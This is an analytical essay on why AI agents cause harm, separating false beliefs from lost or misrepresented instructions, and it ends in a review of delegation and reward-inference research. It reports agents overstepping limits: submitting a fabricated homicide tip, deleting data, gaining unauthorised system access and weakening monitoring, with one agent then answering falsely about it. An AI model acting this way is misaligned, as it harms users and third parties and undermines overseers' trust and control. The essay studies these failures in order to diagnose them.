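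Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data and making destructive submissions, but they did not forbid submitting forms. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia with a form for tips. It wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" in the area, although the page gave no description. It left the contact fields blank and submitted the form. The tip was marked as spam, and the police did not pass it on to investigators.

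The model seems to have been optimising for a completed example task. Anthropic's provisional view is that it was only producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone. If so, the main fault was an incomplete specification. The list of forbidden actions omitted one, and no list could have covered everything an agent might find on random pages.

But the rule against destructive submissions could be read to cover a false police report. An agent that knew detectives might act on its tip had some reason not to submit it. The published evidence does not show whether Haiku 4.5 knew this. It may have treated the page as practice material, in which case it was also wrong about the consequences.

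Another case in Anthropic's report involves the same kind of act but may have a different cause. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, reports that a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, describes what appears to be the same case, in which agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications after their practice environments failed to load. If that is right, the designers had planned for the forms to go nowhere and did not expect them to reach a real office.

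### What an agent's explanation is worth

News stories often quote the agent's apology. When a language model is asked why it did something, it writes a plausible answer based on the text in its context. That text includes a record of its actions, which any reader could also interpret, and a question that may imply it was at fault. The answer may have little to do with what caused the action. The Verge advises caution about the PocketOS account because part of it comes from the chatbot.

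An agent's explanation can also be too vague to distinguish between possible causes. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that an agent mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup, deleted it and apologised for a "typo". A typing error and a mistaken belief need different remedies. Some explanations are false. SecurityWeek reports two incidents in which agents took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken monitoring, and one of the agents later gave a false answer about it.

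An explanation is more useful if someone can check it against a log. In December 2025, after Claude Code had wiped most of a user's Mac, Claude found the responsible command in the log. In the reply quoted by Willison (2025), Claude said that the command listed three project folders and then "~/", which means the user's entire home directory. Anyone who knows the command can confirm this without trusting the model.

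Even a log of commands may not show why an agent deleted something. Docker, which sells software for isolating programs, describes a deletion that a user reported on 28 November, with much the same loss as the December one. Claude Code had accidentally created a folder named "~". When it later tried to remove the folder, the computer interpreted "~" as the home directory and deleted that instead. In that case, the agent had a sensible aim but misjudged what its command would do, whereas the December log does not show why the command included the extra item.

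The full instructions would help, but victims and companies seldom publish them. Yue quoted one sentence of her instructions. An investigator would also need the standing instructions in her configuration files and the summary that replaced the start of her conversation. Anthropic's report leaves out details to avoid exposing weaknesses in the affected websites, which is reasonable but makes its explanations harder to check.

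### How to tell the causes apart

Investigators could distinguish an unforeseen consequence from a lost instruction if they had the exact text the agent received just before the harmful action, along with anything it wrote at that moment about what the action would do. If the instruction is missing from that text, the agent could not have followed it. If the instruction is there and the agent predicted a harmless result, a false belief is the more likely cause.

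The other is to run the agent again from the same point, in a copy of the environment where it can do no damage, and change one thing at a time:

| Change before the rerun | If the agent misjudged the consequence | If it had lost the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | Harm recurs | Harm recurs |
| Add the fact it was missing | Harm stops | Harm recurs |
| Repeat the original instruction | Harm recurs | Harm stops |

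The repeated instruction has to be the one the principal gave. A new rule such as "never delete anything" would stop the harm in both columns, so we couldn't use it to identify the cause. Rerunning the Philadelphia case with a ban on submitting forms would be useless for the same reason. Telling the model that detectives read the tips would be more informative.

Each version also needs many runs, because the same agent can behave differently from one run to the next. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs (21 per cent), affecting real people and organisations. An agent that misbehaves at that rate has about a 31 per cent chance of completing five reruns without misbehaving, so an investigator who had just added a missing fact could easily conclude that the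 addition had fixed the problem. With 20 reruns, the chance falls to about 1 per cent.

The public evidence on Yue's inbox allows part of this test. The agent's command included a comment about trashing everything older than 15 February, which correctly described the command's purpose and was written before anyone asked the agent to justify its behaviour. The agent therefore knew it was deleting emails in bulk. This largely rules out a false belief about the effect of its action and leaves three possibilities: the agent no longer had Yue's instruction, another instruction had overridden it, or the agent had it and disregarded it.

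The text the model received after compaction would show whether her instruction was still there. If it was gone, someone could rerun the agent from that point, once with the instruction restored and once with any leftover "be proactive" line removed instead. If restoring the instruction stopped the deletions, its loss would be enough to explain them. If only removing the other line stopped them, compaction would be at most a partial cause. Until someone publishes such results, a lost instruction is the most likely explanation, mainly because it fits both the timing and the weeks without trouble on the smaller inbox.

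Anthropic has carried out reruns of this kind for more serious cases. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. At first sight, these are clear cases of unexpected consequences, since the testers and the models had the same false belief.

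Anthropic then edited one of the transcripts to make it clearer that the setting was real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions, so the false belief was not the whole cause. Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* reports that one model changed course by itself after recognising a real company's name, while another stopped only when researchers told it plainly that it had no authorization. Correcting the false belief was enough for one model but not for the other.

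### Why incidents are a poor guide to frequency

People hear about incidents that make good stories. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that Crane's post drew 4.5 million views, and the September developer received more than 1,400 replies in five days. Yue's case drew attention because of her job title. An agent that archives three extra emails attracts no attention, and its user may never notice.

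This also distorts any comparison between the mechanisms. A deleted database is obvious within minutes, but an agent that slightly misunderstands what its user values may produce mediocre work for months without causing anything people would call an incident. Most of these cases involve deleted data, but that is weak evidence about which mechanism is more common.

Incident databases do not solve this problem, because many of their entries summarise news stories. The OECD runs one whose summaries of these cases are labelled "AI generated". OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to "misinterpreting a routine task", which sounds like poor representation, although the stronger evidence concerns the token. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent ignored Yue's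 commands, but she believes it had lost the crucial one. A researcher who used these summaries to sort incidents by cause could put both in the wrong category.

Companies that keep complete records can search them for unreported cases, but this is difficult. Anthropic found the Philadelphia tip on 28 September, more than two months after the model sent it. Its first search for the security incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three, but missed a group of transcripts that included a fourth. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

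The rate in the larger collection is four in 481 million, or less than one in 100 million, while AISI's test produced unsanctioned actions in about one run in five. The larger collection includes training exercises and other records in which the model may have had no internet access. AISI's figure comes from a single security exercise with internet access enabled and the usual safeguards switched off. Estimating the risk in everyday use would require counting ordinary tasks in which the agent could destroy something valuable.

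## Are the two mechanisms separate, and do they cover every failure?

A false belief and a lost instruction can cause the same harm, so the two mechanisms may be one problem. Every unexpected consequence might be a case of missing utility, or every poor representation of utility might be a case of missing foresight.

### Is every bad surprise missing utility?

An agent with the principal's full utility function and a true domain model would foresee the harm in every plan and give it full weight. Any surprises it causes should therefore be welcome, like the tea that the robot made in a microwave. On this view, a surprise does harm only if the agent undervalues something.

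This is right about the principal's own false beliefs. The definition of loss includes what the agent optimises and what it believes, but not what the principal believes, so her mistakes can hurt her only through the proxy she writes or the permissions she grants. The owner who thought the agent couldn't reach her archive would still have kept her records if the agent had valued them as she did.

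But the argument assumes that the agent has a true domain model, which a utility function cannot supply. The agent that mistook the archive for duplicates had the principal's full utility function and still left her 150 units worse off. Even with a true model, the outcome can be bad by chance. If there really is a 20 per cent chance that the archive holds unique records, and the agent cannot look inside, deleting it is the best policy, but the result will unpleasantly surprise the principal one time in five.

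Someone could object that a false belief is just a wrong utility function described differently. Suppose two agents cannot look inside the archive. One correctly values the records at 200 but thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that they are unique. The other is certain that they are unique but values them at 40. Both expect to lose 40 units of value by deleting the archive, so they score that option at 90 − 40 = 50 and prefer it to deleting the logs, which scores 40.

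The two faults can produce the same decision, so this choice doesn't show which agent has the false belief. The difference appears when the agents learn more. If someone proves to both that the records are unique, the first agent's score for deletion drops to −110 and it keeps the archive. The second agent's score stays at 50, so it still deletes the archive.

### Is every bad proxy missing foresight?

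In the opposite argument, the principal can foresee what every policy would do. She would see that the best policy for "gigabytes freed" deletes her archive, so she would change the proxy. This explains many failures, including most side effects and reward hacking, where the designers did not think of the trick the agent found.

The principal whose message lost a condition is a counterexample. She had foreseen the deletion of the records and forbidden it, but software cut the words "keep the records" from her message. A defender of the argument could reply that with complete foresight she would have predicted the cut too, and sent a shorter message. But then she would also have predicted the other agent's mistake about duplicates and warned that agent. Foresight that broad would prevent nearly any failure, so we could no longer learn anything from the argument about poor representation in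 particular.

A user may also foresee a problem without being able to fix it. If her robot cannot tell good tea bags from poor ones, she may know exactly what she will get and still have no way to ask for anything better.

How a principal can communicate also matters. LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that robust alignment requires something like natural language, because principals need richer means of communication to convey more complex information. Language lets people build an unlimited number of messages from a finite vocabulary. Someone who can only press thumbs-up or thumbs-down has no direct way to say "delete the archive only if every file in it exists elsewhere". Calling language necessary may be too strong, since an agent can learn some of what people want from how they have arranged a room, though this works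 best for preferences that have already had visible effects.

### Weighing beliefs against values

Each mechanism can therefore occur without the other. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) treat an agent's beliefs and values separately and ask when a principal should delegate to the agent despite misalignment.

They say that a principal *values* an agent if, for every decision she might hand over, she expects the agent's choice to turn out at least as well as any option she could pick herself. She calculates this using her own beliefs and utility function.

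If the agent shares the principal's utility function, this is equivalent to total trust, which requires the principal to expect a quantity to be at least *t* whenever she learns that the agent does.

The condition is stricter if the principal's and agent's utility functions may differ. Suppose the principal learned exactly what the agent believes and wants. Whenever she would then prefer one act to another, the agent must prefer it too, and whenever the agent thinks one event is more likely than another, she must think it at least as likely as the other. Herrmann and colleagues prove this for a rich set of possible acts, under some technical assumptions. An error in belief may cancel an error in value in one decision, but it cannot do so in all of them.

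Hardly any agent will meet this standard, but a principal can still use one that doesn't if she narrows the range of decisions. Their example is a bet that pays 1 if it rains. The principal puts the chance of rain at 50 per cent, and the agent will put it at either 60 or 40 per cent. She thinks the agent is so underconfident that it always rains when the agent says 60 and never when the agent says 40.

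If the bet costs 0.50, the agent buys it only when rain is coming, which earns her 0.25 on average, whereas she would expect to earn nothing by choosing for herself. The agent always buys the bet at 0.30 and never buys it at 0.90, just as she would. Delegating therefore never hurts her. Yet she and the agent still disagree, because if she heard it say 60 per cent, she would willingly pay 0.90.

Suppose we add a bet that costs 0.90 but is available only when the agent says 60 per cent. She regards this bet as a certain profit of 0.10 whenever it is available, but the agent turns it down, so she no longer values the agent over this wider range of decisions. The proof of the general result relies on conditional acts like this one. Similarly, an agent that believes all archives hold duplicates may be good at deleting logs, as long as it has no access to archives.

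Another of their examples shows how the two kinds of error interact. Alice can open a box containing −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, or leave it shut and get nothing. Bob can choose for her, after looking in a second box and seeing one of the values that hers does not contain. But Bob also has feelings about opening boxes. Half the time he enjoys it, which adds 4 to his payoff, and half the time he dislikes it, which subtracts 3. Alice's average payoffs, including two cases added here for comparison, are:

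| | Bob shares Alice's values | Bob has his own feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Bob knows only what Alice knows | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Bob has looked in the second box | 2.33 | 1.92 |

If Alice decides for herself, she always opens the box and averages 2.00. She should therefore not delegate to the Bob of the original example, as Herrmann and colleagues also conclude. His feelings lower her average by 1.00 if he has no extra information, but by only 0.42 if he does. Beliefs and values are separate here, but the harm from one depends on the other, so there is no single figure for how much each contributed to a bad result.

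Better information can make an agent do more harm if it has the wrong goal. If Bob wanted Alice to lose and knew only what she knows, he would leave the box shut, and she would get nothing. If he looked first, he would open it whenever the remaining values were −5 and 3, and she would lose 0.33 on average. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes this point about AI agents that plan ahead. If such an agent has the wrong goal, a better model of what actions do may help it pursue that goal more competently.

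An agent's reach, meaning the options open to it, also affects whether a principal should delegate to it. In a third example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but Alice has access to three boxes and Bob to those plus two better ones. She averages 0.67 per box and he averages 1.90. Even if Bob had a small conflict of interest and kept a fee of 1 each time, Alice would be better off delegating to him. Greater reach can also make things much worse, as it did for the company whose agent found a token that could delete its database.

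This framework assumes that both parties have definite beliefs and utilities and maximise expected utility. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks may not. A language model might treat the archive as valuable in one conversation and worthless in the next, and it would then be unclear whether to call this a change in belief or in value.

### Goals that nobody specified

Even when developers specify the right reward, an agent can learn an undesired goal that produces good results in training but bad ones in new situations. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this failure from a flawed specification.

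The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin, which was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Under the definition used in *CoinRun* (2023), such an agent acts in all environments as if it were maximising some other reward, R′, but this behaviour is also best for the true reward, R, only in the training environments.

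The definition of loss covers this case, but the usual causes of poor representation are missing, since the specification was complete and reached the training process intact. We could call it faulty inference, because training did not distinguish between two goals and the agent acquired the wrong one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) traces the problem to reward functions that produce similar behaviour in training and different behaviour only later. The agent needed to train with the coin in different places, and rewriting the reward would not have helped.

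A developer who had foreseen the confusion could have moved the coin, which seems to support the argument from foresight. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) describe a harder case in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Developers train an agent to answer questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. They also want to know whether the sun was shining, but have no measurements of sunshine to check the agent's answers against.

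An honest agent reports what it believes, while a dishonest one might give whatever answer the developers would judge to be true. Both can get perfect marks in training, and both may understand their subject equally well. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce the honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. Developers can foresee this problem and still have no feedback that rules out the dishonest agent. The theorem does not establish how likely the dishonest agent is, and it does not rule out a solution that examines an agent's internal workings.

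Goals from earlier training can also persist through later training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. They retrained most of the agents on a new target, then tested all 108 in mazes containing two objects. The agents still tended to favour features of their first target, even when the second target didn't share them.

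These leftover preferences were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent. For about 90 per cent of the pairs of objects held back for testing, the scores correctly predicted which one the agent would choose more often. The agents were small networks in simple mazes, but large models are also trained in several stages.

A language model can act on associations that its instructions don't mention. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent reliably fetched a key when it needed to unlock a door. When there was no door and the key was useless, it still influenced the agent's behaviour. The paper suggests that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

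### Principals who change or disagree

So far the principal's utility function has been fixed, but it could change. Suppose she values her records at 20 in March, when the agent deletes the archive. The deletion is worth 90 − 20 = 70 to her, more than deleting the logs would be. By November, she has grown attached to the records and would value them at 200. The agent's loss is zero by her March utility and 150 by her November utility.

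We might call her regret an unexpected consequence if the agent could have predicted that she would change her mind, but this assumes that her later wishes should count. We can't settle whether they should with a better domain model or a clearer message. The problem is even harder if the agent can influence what she comes to want.

The principal may also have no view about an action until she hears of it. In *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness* (Auster and Pavoni, 2024), the principal knows her own payoffs only for actions she is aware of. Someone who has never considered deleting an archive, for example, may not have worked out what its contents are worth to her. Failing to foresee the deletion and lacking a utility for it are then the same problem, so the two mechanisms are closest to being one in this case.

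Several principals can disagree even if each is clear about what they want. Suppose two people share the disk and value free space equally, but one values the records at 200 and the other at nothing. Deleting the logs is worth 40 to each of them. Deleting the archive is worth −110 to the first and 90 to the second. An agent that maximises a weighted average of their utilities deletes the archive if the first person's weight is below 25 per cent. The agent can know both utility functions and every consequence perfectly, yet still lack a justified set of weights and harm one of the two people.

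LaCroix makes room for this by placing misalignment on three axes:

- The objectives axis concerns how well the system's formal objective captures what its principals want.
- The information axis concerns how well people can observe, understand and verify what the system does.
- The principals axis concerns whose interests count, including those of people who neither built nor chose the system.

Improving a system on one axis does not guarantee improving it on another, but failures on different axes can make each other worse. LaCroix's example is software that directs police to where it predicts crime will occur. It uses past arrests as a proxy for crime, but arrests partly reflect where police have patrolled. More patrols lead to more arrests, which seem to justify more patrols. The people in heavily policed areas bear the consequences and have the least power to correct the system.

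LaCroix's first two axes do not quite match poor representation and unexpected consequences. He defines the information axis by what one party knows and the other doesn't, so that axis leaves out a false belief that both share.

LaCroix concludes that alignment is a governance problem that institutions must manage continually and engineers cannot solve alone. One reply, based on work by Gabriel and Keeling, is that people who disagree about values might still agree on a fair procedure for choosing between them. LaCroix answers that a fair procedure helps with the principals axis but doesn't fix bad proxies or missing information. That seems right, because the two people sharing the disk could agree on a vote and the agent could still carry out the result with a false belief about what the archive contains.

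A stronger objection is to LaCroix's claim that AI agents have no inherent values and only instantiate objectives that people designed. Brown and Young's agents had preferences that their latest reward did not specify. These preferences came from training, so LaCroix could still deny that they are inherent. But the distinction makes little practical difference to a user who receives a finished model, because she is delegating to an agent that already has its own preferences, possibly ones that nobody chose.

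Other people can also be harmed when the principal gets what she wants. Carlier and Davidson note that under competitive pressure, such as wartime, a principal might reasonably use an agent that she knows could do something catastrophic. This might leave her better off on average but humanity as a whole worse off. They would study this as a problem of harm to third parties rather than a failure of delegation.

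### Can a model of an unaware principal teach anything?

Carlier and Davidson have doubts about models of unaware principals, which an example they discuss from Stuart Russell illustrates. Someone asks a machine to make the oceans less acidic, and it develops a catalyst that does so but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. If an economist assumes that the principal had not thought of the catalyst, the disaster follows directly from that assumption. The economist would also have to guess what actions a very capable system might discover.

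In the discussion of their essay, one commenter replied that ordinary delegation must be full of unawareness too, so either AI is a very different case or good models of unawareness would contribute to economics in general. Another participant accepted that AI would be very different if it suddenly became far more intelligent than people, but conceded that such a break with past experience counts against the scenario.

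Auster and Pavoni's model is the best reply, although they did not write it as one. Their agent prefers a higher action than the principal does in every situation. The principal decides in advance which actions to permit, but she can only permit those she knows about, and the agent chooses which others to tell her about.

Suppose a purchasing manager always wants to spend $20,000 more than his director would. His ideal price is equally likely to be anything from zero to $100,000, and he learns it only after she has approved a list of products. Each dislikes a price in proportion to the square of its distance from their own ideal. If the director knew about every product, Auster and Pavoni's formulas imply that she would approve all those priced up to $60,000.

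If she knows of nothing near that price, the manager does best to hide all the products between about $43,000 and $77,000 and show her the rest. She then approves everything up to $43,000, plus the one at $77,000. That product is more expensive than she would like, but without it the manager would have to settle for something too cheap whenever the need was great. In this example, she is exactly indifferent about adding it, and the model assumes that she then does what he prefers. If she had known about the $60,000 product from the start, he would have gained nothing by hiding anything.

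It is not obvious in advance that a biased expert would conceal the moderate options and reveal the extreme ones, but there is some evidence that this happens. In earlier work, Auster and Pavoni surveyed about 1,400 Italian investors and found that the less knowledgeable ones had been offered fewer products, which they perceived as more extreme.

In the model, if the principal knows every possible action, it makes no difference whether she lists what the agent may do or what it may not do. If she is unaware of some actions, a list of prohibitions leaves the agent free to take any action she has overlooked and gives it no reason to tell her about it. The instructions for the AI model that sent a false murder tip had this weakness.

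A list of permitted actions may exclude some that the principal would have welcomed. Auster and Pavoni therefore consider a clause that lets the agent, once it has seen the situation, propose new actions that the principal can accept or refuse. They give conditions under which this clause always benefits the principal, although the agent may then reveal less at the start.

These results do not transfer directly to the disk agent, which had no hidden preference for deleting archives and concealed nothing. They also take the principal's blind spots as given, so Carlier and Davidson are right that such a model cannot estimate how likely people are to overlook a catastrophic action. It can still help a principal decide how to word her permissions when she suspects she has overlooked something but does not know what.

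## Can an agent recover what its principal meant?

A principal who has overlooked something cannot mention it in her instructions. But her instructions are still evidence of what she wants, especially if the agent knows what situation she had in mind when she wrote them. The agent can also learn from what she does, or ask her.

### Reading a reward in context

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a stated reward as evidence of what the designer wants, not as a definition of it. In the paper's example, an engineer programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She does not consider lava, so her reward does not cover it, and a robot that encounters lava may drive straight into it.

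A reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour in the places Alice considered. Her silence about lava is therefore no evidence that she doesn't mind it. The method assumes that designers tend to choose proxies that work well, by their true standard, in the environment they are designing for. The agent's belief about the true reward is then:

P(w | p) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·f(p)) / Z(w)

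Here *p* is the proxy, and *w* is a candidate for the true reward, written as a list of weights on features such as time spent on grass. f(p) is the features the agent would collect on average by optimising *p* in the designer's environment, so w·f(p) is how good those results are if *w* is the true reward. P(w) is the agent's belief in *w* before it sees *p*, and β measures how reliable the designer is. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β × w·f(q)) over every proxy *q* the designer could have written. Dividing by Z(w) means that *w* gains support only if *p* scores well under *w* compared with the other proxies.

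Suppose the disk owner thinks her archive is out of the agent's reach. The agent thinks the records are equally likely to be worth 0 or 200 to her, and that she could have written either "gigabytes freed" or "gigabytes freed, minus 200 if the records are lost". In the environment she has in mind, the agent would delete the logs under either proxy, giving her a utility of 40 whatever the records are worth. The agent therefore learns nothing about their value from her choice of the shorter proxy, and still thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that they are worth 200.

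Now suppose she knew that the agent could delete the archive. The shorter proxy then yields 90 if the records are worthless and −110 if they are valuable, while the longer one yields 40 either way. With β at 0.02, she would write the shorter proxy 73 per cent of the time if the records are worthless and 5 per cent of the time if they are valuable. If she writes the shorter proxy, the agent should lower its probability that the records are valuable to 6 per cent, even though her words are the same as before.

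Z(w) is hard to compute because each possible proxy requires solving a separate planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. The first samples a limited number of proxies. In the second, the agent works out how it would behave under the stated proxy in the designer's environment, then applies ordinary inverse reinforcement learning as if it had watched an expert behave that way β times.

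### Planning for the worst case

If an agent with a range of candidate rewards maximises the expected reward, it maximises their average and ignores how much they disagree. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of candidates and have the agent choose the path whose lowest score across the sample is highest. Some candidates penalise lava heavily, so the robot goes round it.

The reference point used to score plans can change which one the agent chooses. If the disk agent measures each plan against doing nothing, deleting the logs scores 40 at worst and deleting the archive scores −110 at worst, so it deletes the logs. If it measures each plan against deleting the archive, that plan scores 0 under every candidate, while deleting the logs scores 150 if the records are valuable and −50 if they are worthless. Deleting the archive now has the better worst score, so the cautious agent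 deletes the archive. In preliminary trials, the best reference point was the average result in the designer's environment, which here means deleting the logs.

In simulated grids, the robot reliably avoided lava when it had a feature that identified lava. It also coped with lava that looked like the target to one of its two sensors. The sensors had always agreed in the designer's environment, so the robot could not tell which one her reward should rely on, and it went to a target that both recognised. Results were worse when the stated reward depended on a classifier that labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. No simple weighted sum of the raw sensor readings reproduces those labels, so the robot had to find a sum that roughly matched the behaviour the labels led to, and work out how uncertain that sum was.

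The method requires the principal only to write the reward. It addresses poor representation of her utility, in particular when she did not foresee the situation. It does not help an agent that wrongly believes an archive holds duplicates, because that agent already has the right utility function.

Reasoning from what the principal had in mind can do harm if the agent is wrong about what that was. The owner whose message lost the words "keep the records" knew that the agent could delete her archive. An agent that knew this, but not that software had cut her message, would make the second calculation above and become more confident that the records were worthless. Worst-case planning would then save them only if the agent's sample included the 6 per cent candidate.

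Caution also has a drawback, much as it does with impact penalties. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava. Their method is also limited because they write every reward as a weighted sum of features. If the robot recorded terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum would represent the true reward well. A follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), requires only that the agent can start with some belief over possible rewards and approximately update it.

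### A game with a shared payoff

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) gives the principal an active part, as a human playing a game with a robot. At the start, chance determines the state of the world and a parameter θ, which fixes the human's reward function. The human sees θ, but the robot knows only how likely each value is. At every step, both see the state, choose an action and see what the other did. Both also receive the human's reward, so a robot that learns she wants coffee tries to get her some without wanting any itself.

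Games in which players hold private information are usually very hard to solve, because each player may have to reason about everything the other has seen. In this game, the only private information is θ. The paper's main theorem shows that the game can therefore be reduced to a problem with a single decision-maker, whose hidden state combines the state of the world with θ. With 100 world states and ten possible values of θ, there are 1,000 hidden states. Some best pair of policies therefore depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ, not on how the robot arrived at that belief.

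The robot has a reason to learn θ because it gets more reward if it knows θ. A disk agent with the right objective would give up some reward to look inside an archive that might hold unique records. Similarly, an agent that is unsure what the records are worth to the owner will ask her, without being programmed to ask, if it expects to gain more reward from the answer than it loses by asking.

Wanting to teach the robot her preferences can change what the human does. In the paper's example, she makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. If she considered only her own turn, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her items are worth 1.00, but the robot makes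 50 of each, worth 50. In the best pair of policies, she makes one of each whenever a paperclip is worth between about 0.446 and 0.554.

A robot can learn more about what a person values when she acts to teach it, which is a problem for learning methods that assume people act as if no robot were watching. In a navigation test with 500 random reward functions, simulated humans who acted to inform the robot got better results from it than those who only collected the most reward. In one case, the human collecting the most reward went to the best area and stayed there, while the one teaching the robot visited both good areas and so showed it more of what she valued.

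This approach requires more effort from the principal than the others here. In the navigation test, the human spent half of the available time demonstrating. The approach also addresses only poor representation. Both players know which actions exist and what they do, so the game cannot model an owner who wrongly thinks her archive is out of reach, or an agent that is wrongly sure the archive holds duplicates.

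The best pair of policies also requires the human and the robot to agree on how to interpret each other, and the paper acknowledges that nobody can program a person to follow an agreed policy. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.1 to the human and a staple 0.9. She makes two paperclips, assuming the robot will make the staples. The robot infers that she prefers paperclips and makes 90 of them, which are worth 9 to her, whereas 90 staples would have been worth 81.

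A robot can also misjudge its principal's reliability. It learns nothing from her if it expects her to act at random, and if it expects her to act perfectly, it cannot distinguish between the many rewards that would lead to the same path. In the navigation test, the robot did best when it expected her reliability to be somewhere in between.

In theory, when the robot can learn nothing more, it should act on its average estimate of her reward. The lava robot was built to plan for the worst case instead. Averaging is best for her if the robot's beliefs about her are sound. Worst-case planning helps protect her in case they are not, but she misses out whenever the unfamiliar thing turns out to be gold.

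### Asking only where expectations are in doubt

Mechergui and Sreedharan offer an algorithm in which the agent questions the principal only when it cannot meet all the expectations she might have. The algorithm starts from her stated reward, the robot domain and a copy of the human domain. They assume that her expectations consist of goal states the agent must visit and forbidden states it must never enter, and that every policy she would consider optimal meets those expectations.

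1. In the human domain, the agent calculates the highest value that any policy can achieve under her reward.
2. For each state, it looks for a policy with that value that visits the state. If there is none, it lists the state as possibly forbidden.
3. For each state, it looks for a policy with that value that avoids the state. If there is none, it lists the state as a possible goal.
4. In the robot domain, it looks for a policy that visits all the possible goals and avoids all the possibly forbidden states. It measures how far a policy falls short on each listed state and minimises the total shortfall.
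5. If the total is zero, it follows that policy without asking anything. Otherwise, it asks her about the states where the policy falls short ("Do I need to avoid this?" or "Do I need to visit this?").
6. It treats the requirements she confirms as fixed, drops the ones she rejects and returns to step 4. If no policy can meet the fixed requirements, it reports that there is no solution.

The agent solves steps 1 to 4 as linear programs, a standard type of optimisation problem, whose unknowns are the discounted frequencies of each action in each state. As printed, the constraint for goals only requires a frequency of at least zero, which every policy meets, so the intended minimum must be some small positive amount.

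Under these assumptions, the two lists contain everything the principal requires, along with many states she doesn't care about. The agent cannot assume that high-reward states are her goals, because people also reward intermediate states to guide a robot toward a goal.

The owner who thought her archive was out of reach would do well with this algorithm. In her domain, no policy deletes the archive, so the agent lists that result as possibly forbidden. It can delete the logs instead, as she expected, without asking her anything. If the archive held only junk, though, she would get 40 instead of 90 and never hear about the alternative, because the algorithm tries to meet her expectations rather than improve on them.

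The algorithm could even help the agent that mistook the archive for duplicates. The owner correctly believed the records were unique, so the best policy in her domain spares the archive, and the agent would follow it. If she had also thought the archive held duplicates, the agent would have deleted it.

The lost condition leads to the worst result. The agent knows that the owner thinks it can delete the archive, and it was told only to "free as much space as possible". In her domain, every optimal policy for that objective deletes the archive, so the agent lists the deletion as a possible goal. The agent is able to delete the archive, and it doesn't ask the owner any questions.

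### What the grid tests show

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on five kinds of small grid, with a program answering the questions truthfully. The ranges below cover four grid sizes, from 3 × 3 to 12 × 12.

| Grid | What the simulated human has wrong | Average questions | Expectations broken by the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | Unaware of a moving walkway | 2.2–14.3 | 1.6–3.6 |
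| Obstacles | The obstacles | 2.4–11.8 | 1.4–6.0 |
| Four rooms | Which doors the robot may use | 1.4–4.4 | 1.0–1.4 |
| Puddle | Where the different terrain is | 2.4–5.0 | 0.9–1.3 |
| Maze | Which paths are open | 1.7–7.5 | 1.0–1.5 |

The algorithm is designed never to settle on a policy that breaks an expectation. It took less than five minutes even on the largest grids, while an older method, which asks about possible side effects, solved none of the problems within 30 minutes. Although fourteen questions is few for a grid of 121 squares, it is still a lot to ask about a single task.

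The baseline in the last column is a weak, modified version of inverse reward design. To save time, Mechergui and Sreedharan did not calculate a posterior over rewards. They gave every possible goal a high reward and every possibly forbidden state a negative one, then had the agent maximise the total. This leaves out the range of candidate rewards and the worst-case planning, which kept the robot out of the lava in the original. The baseline also could not ask questions, while its competitor could and received correct answers. The comparison shows that asking helps when the agent is unsure which states matter, but it is weak evidence about how well inverse reward design works.

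Access to the human domain is a big advantage, because it means knowing what the principal believes about every action, including where she is wrong. An error about her beliefs can remove the doubt that would have made the agent ask a question. For example, if the agent wrongly assumes that the owner knows it can reach her archive, it will read "gigabytes freed" as a request to delete the archive and will delete it without asking, just as it did when her condition was lost.

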